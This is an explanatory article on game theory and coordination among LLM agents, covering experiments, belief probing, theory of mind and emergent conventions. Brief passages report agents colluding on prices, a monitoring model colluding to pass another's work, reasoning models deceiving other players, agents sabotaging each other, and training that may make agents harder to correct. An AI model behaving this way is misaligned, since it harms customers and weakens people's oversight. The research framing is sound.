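# Strategic Reasoning and Coordination in Groups of Large Language Model Agents

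## Agents, games and three ways that groups fail

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. On its own, it can only respond to a prompt with words. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools that let it act. It can edit a file or place an order, look at the result, and decide what to do next. As people hand more work to these agents, the agents increasingly interact with one another in shared codebases, markets and negotiations. Research on their strategic reasoning and coordination examines how well they choose when the result also depends on what others choose, and what goes wrong when many agents make such choices at once. The field takes most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, and most of its evidence from experiments in which models play games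 or share a task.

### Subagents and peers

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as an LLM plus a "harness". The harness, more commonly called a scaffold, is ordinary program code that writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, runs any tool call it contains, stores what happened, and calls the model again. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in the text in their context, their scaffold and their underlying model.

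Many multi-agent products use a hierarchy, in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits up the job and sends a piece to each subagent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives two examples. The coding program Claude Code delegates subtasks through a "Task tool", and Claude Research coordinates several instances of Claude 4. The orchestrator uses a subagent much as it would use a search engine. It sends a request and gets back a result, and if the result is poor, it can discard it and ask again.

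Peers each have their own instructions, often from different people, and none has the final say. Two developers may each send an agent into the same repository, or one firm's purchasing agent may deal with another firm's sales agent. Anthropic judged in August 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

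The difference lies in the position, since the same model can fill either role, but habits from one role may carry over to the other. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) reports OpenAI's view that training models to serve as subagents helped cause an incident in which agents meant to work independently deferred to one another.

### Two small games

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that assigns each player a number for every combination of strategies. In a game where all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is an action or a probability distribution over actions (a "mixed" strategy).

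The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Agents A and B each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore a dominated action, meaning that another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for B, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect.

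Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Formally, each player *i*'s equilibrium strategy *s\*ᵢ* satisfies *Uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(sᵢ, s\*₋ᵢ)* for every alternative *sᵢ*, where *Uᵢ* is the player's expected payoff and *s\*₋ᵢ* is the other players' equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium can still leave room for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would be such a change, but neither player can bring it about alone. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Repeated play can sustain cooperation, because a player who defects in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds.

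In the stag hunt the obstacle is doubt. Each hunter goes after stag, which takes two, or hare, which takes one.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither action is dominated. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, although the first is a Pareto improvement on the second. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, stag is worth 4*p* on average and hare is worth 3, so A should hunt stag only when *p* is above 3/4. Two agents who would both hunt stag if they were sure of each other can still both hunt hare, because each is only 70% sure that the other will hunt stag.

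In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation shows that a selfish player's best choice does not depend on its belief about B. If B cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so defecting yields exactly 1 more at every *p*. Skill at predicting other players therefore doesn't help a selfish player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, though it can decide the result in the stag hunt. This makes a model's score on one game weak evidence of how it will play the other.

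### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

In a purely cooperative setting, all players rank the outcomes identically. For example, when one user's agents plan a holiday, the flight agent and the hotel agent both succeed if the dates match and both fail if they don't. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two humans rarely share a goal this exactly, while a developer can easily give two AI systems precisely the same one. Agents with symmetric goals can still be in conflict. If two fans each send an agent to buy the last ticket to a concert, one agent wins only if the other loses, so their setting is zero-sum.

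Mixed-motive settings lie between these extremes. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a used car would both rather close a deal than walk away, but they disagree about the price. Hao and colleagues write such a player's payoff as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a payoff the whole group shares, with α between 0 and 1. Both of the small games above are mixed-motive, though the stag hunt is close to the cooperative end because both players like the same outcome best.

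How well designers can prepare an agent without knowing the other players depends on the setting. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so a team can perfect a poker program before knowing whom it will face. Hammond and colleagues note that cooperative and mixed-motive settings offer no such guarantee. These settings often have many good solutions that are incompatible with each other, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right.

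### How LLM agents differ from the players in the theory

A player in classical game theory chooses from a fixed list of actions and knows its payoff for each combination of players' actions. An LLM agent reads a description and writes a reply, which the scaffold turns into a move. Its possible actions are all the texts it could produce. The experimenter sets the numbers in the payoff table, but the model's goals come from its training and prompt and may include things the table leaves out.

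Wording can therefore change the choice while the payoffs stay the same. In an early demonstration, Lorè and Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 the same games under different cover stories. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reconstructed the cooperation rates from the published charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials when the story was a business meeting between chief executives, and in about 296 of 300 when it was a conversation between friends. GPT-3.5 moved much less, from 26 to 97, but mainly because it cooperated little under either story, so its steadiness is not evidence of skill. These models are long obsolete. People show the effect too, and in a classic experiment their cooperation changed with whether the game's name suggested a community or a market.

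Newer models are still sensitive to how a game is presented. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest from late 2025, on high-stakes scenarios such as an arms race in autonomous weapons. When the prisoner's dilemma was presented only as a story, pairs of the same model both cooperated in 47% of cases on average. Adding the numerical payoffs to the story lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and one related game. When given only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time.

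Some changes in wording also change the problem. A story about drones introduces civilians who are not in the payoff table, and a model that spares them may be responding sensibly to that difference. Sensitivity to the order of the options is harder to justify. In a game where two agents only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order lowered performance by 10.5 points on average, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites earlier findings that changing the language of the prompt can shift cooperation about as much as changing the model.

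Finally, many of the players can be copies. Software is easy to duplicate, only a few companies can afford to train the best models, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) observes that agents in one interaction already commonly run on the same model family. Copies tend to repeat each other's mistakes. They also make equilibrium harder to apply. Equilibrium is defined by what a player gains from changing its own action while the others' actions stay fixed, but a player may expect its copies to choose as it does. Suppose A expects B to make the same choice as A with probability *q*. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma then has an expected payoff of 2*q*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 3/4.

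The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this line of thought superrationality. Its critics reply that A's choice does not cause B's, so A still earns 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. Philosophers have not settled the question, but models respond when told how similar the other player is. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a repeated public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Telling a model that it was playing against itself rather than "another AI agent" significantly changed how much it cooperated. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which covers nine models and five games, agents typically defected, but cooperation emerged as the similarity score rose. That could be superrational reasoning or another effect of wording.

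### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published the report by Hammond and colleagues in February 2025. Several later works have adopted the report's classification, which sorts failures by whether the designers wanted the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination occurs when cooperation is desirable and agents share the same goals but fail to coordinate their actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the experiment gave the models conflicting conventions, it illustrates one way miscoordination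 can arise but provides little evidence of how often it does.

When cooperation is wanted and the agents' goals only partly agree, the failure is conflict. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves a Pareto improvement unused. This includes war and mutual defection. Strictly, it also includes two hunters in a stag hunt who both settle for hare, though most people would call them uncoordinated. For agents that sabotage one another, it is more useful to define conflict narrowly, as harmful struggle between agents whose goals are partly incompatible. The term "social dilemma" covers cases without open struggle. Fully opposed goals cannot produce a failure of wanted cooperation, because a zero-sum game has no joint gain to miss.

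Collusion is cooperation that the designers, or society, did not want. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two shops, where "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting the rival. Moving from mutual defection (1, 1) to mutual cooperation (2, 2) is still a Pareto improvement for the shops, but the payoff table leaves out the customers, who pay the higher price. Collusion can also arise between agents with compatible goals, for instance when a model meant to check another model's work lets it pass. Hammond and colleagues warn that many AI safety proposals depend on the systems involved not cooperating.

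All three failures appeared in experiments Anthropic published in August 2026. Coding agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 abandoned changes that conflicted with each other, seller agents agreed on minimum prices, and agents given incompatible instructions for the same program attacked each other's work.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven overlapping risk factors that can lead to these failures, and they do not claim that the list is complete.

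- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that another needs, as the seller of a used car does.
- **Network effects:** errors spread along connections, and small changes in who talks to whom can alter the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or users' choices about which agents to keep, can favour aggressive or deceptive ones.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
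- **Commitment and trust:** agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals, while agents that can may also make believable threats.
- **Emergent agency:** a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups open new routes for attack, such as malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent.

Better models will probably not reduce all three failures equally. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents communicate and reason better, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse because in those cases the agents' own goals work against the desired result. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a technical fault that shared standards and error handling can reduce, but goes further on conflict and collusion, arguing that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift into them when that maximises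 their utility, whatever their safety training.

The word "inevitably" is hard to reconcile with the results of Cobben and colleagues. On the same prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the cooperative outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Defending the claim by saying that Claude's real utility must include other people's welfare would leave it predicting very little, because training partly determines that utility. A weaker version still holds, which is that firms have a reason to replace cooperative agents if those agents lose them money.

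Remedies for one kind of failure can also make another more likely. Anderson argues that agents trained to go along with a group are easier to draw into collusion, and that agents trained to compete or to resist exploitation may become more prone to conflict and harder for people to correct.

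## How an agent infers what others want and acts on it

To choose well when other agents are involved, an agent has to observe what the others do, form a belief about what it cannot see, and pick the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. A belief here assigns probabilities to possibilities, such as a rival holding a high card or a partner turning up.

For example, in the stag hunt with the payoffs given earlier, hunting stag is better only if the partner does so with a probability above 3/4. Suppose the partner has hunted stag in nine of the last ten rounds. A simple estimate adds one imaginary round of stag and one of hare to the record, so that a short run of identical moves doesn't produce certainty. The estimated probability that the partner hunts stag is then (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83. Stag has an expected payoff of 4 × 10/12 ≈ 3.33, compared with 3 for hare,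 so the agent should hunt stag.

Each step can go wrong. An agent that misreads two of the stag rounds as hare counts seven stag rounds in ten, estimates the chance of stag at 8/12, and hunts hare. Another counts correctly but gives so much weight to the partner's single hare, which came in the latest round, that its estimate drops to 0.6. A third reaches 0.83 and still hunts hare, perhaps because hare was listed first. All three make the same bad move, so their moves alone do not show which step failed.

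### What a model represents and what it reports

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) separated the steps by comparing the truth about a game with what they decoded from a model's internal state and with the model's answers to questions. Decoding requires access to that internal state, so they mainly used three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

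The models played three kinds of game. In the repeated matrix games, a model chose A or B against an opponent that picked its moves at random with fixed probabilities. The prompt gave all the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of history, but not the opponent's probabilities. In Generalized Kuhn Poker, a small poker game, three players each received one private card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, a party game, four players see a list of 16 words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, learns which word is secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. Games with hidden roles also involve deception, but here they were used to test inference.

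As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. A linear probe is a formula, *f(h) = Wh + b*, that turns this list into a prediction. Sobotka and colleagues fitted *W* and *b* on games whose hidden facts they knew, then tested the probe on new games. They took *h* from the end of the prompt, just before the model produced its move, and called the probe's output the model's internal belief. To get its verbal belief, they gave the model the same information and asked, for example, which card Player 0 most likely held.

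The internal beliefs were more accurate about the opponent's probabilities, the game's Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity, so a model can have more information about a rival than its answers show. The exception among the five tests was the secret word in The Chameleon. An ordinary probe did not suit that task, so the researchers used a cruder measure of how closely the hidden state lined up with each candidate word.

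However, that information became less reliable as the task got harder. In one test, the prompt described two possible opponents, such as one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63% of the time, and the model had to tell from the history which one it faced. Probes on the larger models identified the right opponent in more than 75% of games, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell below 65% when each possible opponent had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds. It was sometimes close to chance when the prompt gave only the two opponents' payoffs, so the model first had to work out how each would play.

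The models did not always play worse when their beliefs were less accurate. In a version where every prompt included the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the hardest condition, more often than in the easiest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have reacted directly to the history and payoffs without working out which opponent they faced, which would mean that an agent can do well in a simple game without that inference.

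Some of the opponent's moves were also easier to recover from the hidden states than others. In the 15th round, probes on Llama learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves fastest and the middle ones slowest, which resembles the primacy and recency effects in human memory. An opponent might exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end, though the researchers did not test this.

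The models' beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule, which specifies how much each new observation should change a belief. Suppose a partner is either a steady type that hunts stag 90% of the time or a fickle type that hunts it 50% of the time. Each time the partner chooses stag, the odds on "steady" should be multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each time it chooses hare, by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in a model's beliefs and the changes the rule requires. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two. Llama's updates in the matrix games started at about the right size but became too small in later rounds.

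### From belief to action

For the last step, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in the matrix games if it had always chosen the best action given its internal belief. Choosing that way would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama would have gained 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy, whereas its actual play got only 34.4% of the way from random to optimal.

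The 95% is a share of games, so it includes games in which a model lost only a little because it gave the right action a probability of 0.9. The conclusion still held when the researchers replaced each model's probabilities with its single most likely move. Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but when B was better, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama favored A even when B was listed first.

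The researchers also tried to change the models' play by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state, a technique called steering. In the matrix games, this moved play towards the expected pattern in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, steering gpt-oss did about as well as chance. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' moves far more than steering did, but it did not reliably improve their payoffs.

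A probe might make an inference itself rather than detect a belief the model holds. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history and payoffs. It stayed near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did better, so the model must have done some of the inference. A harder problem is that a network can contain information that does not guide its behaviour, and many accounts of belief require that a belief guide action. By that standard, the weak effects of steering are evidence against calling this information a belief. Sobotka and colleagues define belief by accuracy instead. They reply that the information is available to every later part of the network, so a failure to use it is exactly the gap between belief and action that they describe.

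Their reply is reasonable, but the 95% figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. In the matrix games, the opponent's strategy is close to the share of each move in the history, and the predictor trained on raw history estimated it almost as well as the probe did. The figure therefore shows that the models did worse than someone who counted moves and did one short calculation, but not that they had counted the moves and ignored the result. The models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated when asked, which is better evidence for the reply.

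The paper's appendix extends the tests to GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though only through their answers. Reasoning in writing first helped GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 a lot. Their stated beliefs were more accurate in almost all tests, they handled the red and blue rounds better than the simpler version, and they mostly lost the letter bias. They still drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, could have raised its payoff by acting on its own stated belief in 8.5% of games with two actions and in 28.1% of games with three. The gap between stated belief and action has shrunk a great deal in the simplest games, but it widens again in slightly larger ones.

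### "I think that you think"

Giving an opponent fixed probabilities is a simplification, because real partners and rivals also form beliefs, including beliefs about the agent predicting them. In the stag hunt, A should hunt stag if B will, B will if B expects A to, and so on without end. Level-k models cut this chain off at a level-0 player, who follows some simple habit without thinking about others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and in general *a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)*, where BR stands for best response.

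The usual example is a guessing game, which *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) uses as its test case. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose at random and average 50, so level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22 and level 3 picks 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but a player does best by reasoning one level deeper than the others. Against level-1 players, the target is about 22, so 0 is a poor choice. In a refinement called the cognitive hierarchy, a player expects the others to be a mixture of lower levels. If it thinks half are at level 0 and half at level 1, it expects an average of about 41.7 and picks 27.8.

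People usually reason only a few steps about what others will do. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on 16 guessing games from an earlier experiment in which human subjects averaged just under two steps. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, took more steps than the humans, while a Claude model without built-in reasoning mostly took zero or one.

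Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated depth across a wider range of games. They had 22 models play 13 games 30 times each and fitted a statistical model to the choices. It assumes that a player's level follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ and that higher levels choose the better action more reliably, at a rate set by a second number, γ. The reported depth is the τ that best reproduces a model's choices. These are some of the results for the basic version of three games:

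| Model | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Granite 3.1 MoE (3 billion parameters) | 1.10 | 3.40 | 3.90 |

Counting ties, o3-mini came first in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. No model led in every game, and model size did not determine the ranking. The models' written reasoning suggested that some formed a belief about the opponent, while others used maximin, picking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Longer reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia and colleagues told models to think step by step, which raised Claude 3 Opus's depth from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperation game. Depth also shifted when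 the prompt assigned the model a sex or a sexual orientation, though neither should matter in a game of numbers.

An estimated depth that varies from 4.74 to 0.14 is hard to interpret as a trait of the model. The mixed-motive game is a prisoner's dilemma, where every level above 0 prefers to defect, so the fit cannot describe a player who usually cooperates. The closest it can come is a player who chooses at random, with a τ near zero. It would therefore assign a low depth to a model that cooperates on principle and a high depth to a tiny model that always defects. The data from a symmetric game with two actions also amount to little more than one proportion, yet the fit has to estimate both τ and γ from them. The rankings from the prisoner's dilemma in particular deserve little weight.

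*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) raises two more general objections to such tests. First, famous games are common in the training data, so a model may know the answer without reasoning. Second, in many games different depths of reasoning produce the same move. For example, if two players divide a set of items and a level-0 player claims some of them, the level-1 response is to claim the rest. The level-2 response is to claim the original items, which is the same move the level-0 player made.

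Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which each level of reasoning has its own move. In one, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers up to 20. A player earns a large bonus for being exactly 3 below the neighbour on the left, and a small one for being exactly 7 above the neighbour on the right. The right moves for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11 and then 18, so a model that just keeps subtracting 3 gets the fifth move wrong. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning switched on where possible. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models remained accurate through ten levels, far more than people manage. When they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves, accuracy fell sharply. Their mistakes came from using the wrong number of reasoning steps rather than miscalculating the best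 response.

This suggests that the main difficulty is forming beliefs about others, whereas the open-weight models that Sobotka and colleagues studied also had trouble acting on their beliefs. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference, since those models had to reply with only a move, without written reasoning. Written reasoning seems to correct errors in the final calculation more easily than errors in interpreting someone else's behaviour.

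### Modelling minds or matching patterns

Researchers have debated the same issue in terms of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use it. In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know the marble was moved. Van Duijn and colleagues report that frontier models match humans on many such tests, but researchers disagree about what that shows.

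Sceptics argue that theory of mind in language models breaks easily. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that models failed after small changes to the test stories, such as making a container transparent so that the character can see inside. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), most authors have reached sceptical conclusions. Zhang and Sarkar cite two 2026 studies of games that also support this view. In one, performance dropped sharply when random payoffs replaced those of well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the textbook strategy after altered payoffs had made it wrong. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) adds that most models hardly adapted their replies even when the prompt explicitly stated the user's psychological state. This last result is weaker evidence, since a model might understand two users perfectly well and still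 answer them alike because its training rewarded consistency.

Evidence from inside the models supports the other side. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, could separately decode what a story's character believed and what was actually true. Steering the models along those directions changed their answers, which is evidence that the models use the distinction. Models may also fail on some altered stories because they misunderstand the physical world. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses findings that many errors have this cause. For example, a model that has only read about transparent bags may not realise that people can see through them. Reasoning models also cope better with altered tests, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). Memorisation cannot easily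 explain ten levels of correct play in games that Zhang and Sarkar had newly designed or altered.

A model that has learned a procedure for tracking who knows what, and can apply it to new cases, is modelling others in the sense that matters for coordination, even if the procedure is built from learned patterns. The evidence supports the claim that recent models can do this, especially when they reason in writing, but not that they can be relied on to do it unprompted. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting a mental state in words, from functional theory of mind, which is acting in line with the prediction. Having the literal kind does not guarantee having the functional kind. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested the functional kind by making models act on what they and others knew instead of describing it. Reasoning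 models succeeded, but they also readily deceived other players, so the skill can be used against other agents as well as to cooperate with them.

### Training models to predict one another

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever earns a reward, does little to teach this skill, because a player can win a game through luck without understanding its opponent. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for understanding the opponent. Before each move, the model thinks freely and then fills in four fields: what the opponent intended with its last move, what the opponent expects the model to do now, what the model itself intends, and what it predicts the opponent will do next.

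The opponent is also a language model that fills in these fields, so the training program can check the model's guesses. It compares the guessed intention with the opponent's stated intention, the guessed expectation with the opponent's stated prediction, and the predicted move with the actual next move. The base model rates the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and the average is the reasoning score. The opponent's entries are available only in training, so in a real game the model has to rely on its guesses.

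The learning method is group-relative: at each turn the model writes several alternative lines of reasoning, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. With scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. He and colleagues multiply this reasoning signal by a weight ω and add it to an ordinary signal based on game results: *A = A(results) + ω · A(reasoning)*.

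They applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and reported an average gain of 22.1%. This matches the mean relative improvement over the untrained model across all 14 scores in the paper. The gain averaged about 25% on the three games used in training and 19% on three harder games the model had not seen. In MiniHanabi, a cooperative card game, the model's score rose from 58.5 to 80.2, while GPT-5-mini scored 86.0. The comparison of thoughts seems to matter, since a version that filled in the fields but got no reward for accurate guesses did not beat the baselines in that game.

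Better scores do not quite prove better insight into opponents, though. In the poker tests, the opponent was a bot playing a Nash equilibrium strategy. No insight can exploit such a bot, so a higher score against it shows fewer mistakes rather than a better understanding of the other player. The model also did best when it moved in the same turn order as in training.

Playing with unfamiliar partners is a more direct test. *ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict its partner's reasoning as ten lists of numbers instead of words, on the grounds that a sentence commits the model to one guess while numbers can keep several open. The training did not reward winning. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the average score rose from 94.7 to 106.7, compared with 97.6 for a version trained to write its prediction in words. An agent given its partner's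 actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the training achieved about half the gain possible with that knowledge. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger partner that the model had never trained with, the average gain was 17.3 points.

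## Coordinating with a partner who shares the goal

Agents that share a goal still have to settle on one of several equally good joint plans, and each may have to guess which one the other will follow. Partners may also hold different information, so that neither can find the best plan alone.

Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, so equilibrium theory gives no reason to prefer 50 to 37, and players who choose at random win 1% of the time. People do better because many say 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points, meaning options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. A convention, such as driving on the left, also helps people coordinate, because they have a shared history of following it.

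### Matching without messages

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions that people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options, such as five times of the week, with one of three instructions. Players told to "pick" chose any option, those told to "guess" had to predict a partner's choice, and those told to "coordinate" earned points only if they and their partner chose the same option.

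The normalised coordination index measures how well the answers agree. If *mⱼ* of *n* players choose option *j*, two players drawn at random match with probability *Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)*. Multiplying this by the number of options gives a score of about 1 for random choices and, on a question with five options, 5 for complete agreement. If 30 of 50 people choose Saturday night and five choose each of the other four times, the chance of a match is 950/2,450, or 39%, and the index is 1.94. These are the averages over 14 questions in each city:

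| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models (70B) | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models (72B) | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models seem to match or beat people at coordinating, but most of their agreement was already there before they were asked to coordinate. On the Nottingham questions, people's index rose by 0.98 when they had to coordinate, whereas Llama's rose by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. Related models tend to answer a question the same way, which helps when they are partnered with each other but doesn't show that a model has reasoned about its partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly outscored them on the Nottingham questions that called for guessing or coordinating.

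Models and people also differ in what they find salient. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so an option's position couldn't help predict a partner's choice. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. In a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option anyway.

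A prompt recommending the most distinctive option raised agreement among the models on some questions, but they agreed on answers such as Ontario and winning nothing, which doesn't help a human partner. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's Nottingham answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the coordination index was 0.87 lower than for people alone. Asking the model to answer as someone from Nottingham reduced the drop to 0.49, while the prompt favouring distinctive options increased it to 1.04. The standard prompt described the partner as another LLM, which may explain part of the 0.87 drop.

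### How a group settles on a convention

Without an obvious focal point, a group can still build a convention through repeated play. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with the naming game. In the main experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, then gained 100 points if the two letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see a record of their own last five meetings, but the prompt didn't mention the wider group.

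Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents all settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, but Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached consensus.

A far simpler model, the theoretical naming game, produces much the same curve. As *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes it, each agent keeps a list of words. If the listener already knows the speaker's word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it. A more common word produces more matches, and each match deletes competing words, so a small lead grows until one word is left. Agents can therefore reach consensus without any insight into other minds.

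Which letter wins is harder to predict. When Llama 3.1 agents had only Q and M to choose from, they showed no significant preference in their first two meetings, choosing M 50.8% of the time in the first. By the third, they chose M 56.3% of the time. This bias toward M came from how the model responded to mixed records. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing a single agent with no history would miss this bias.

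Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the rival letter. To overturn a settled convention, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in an experiment with people. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any of these agents.

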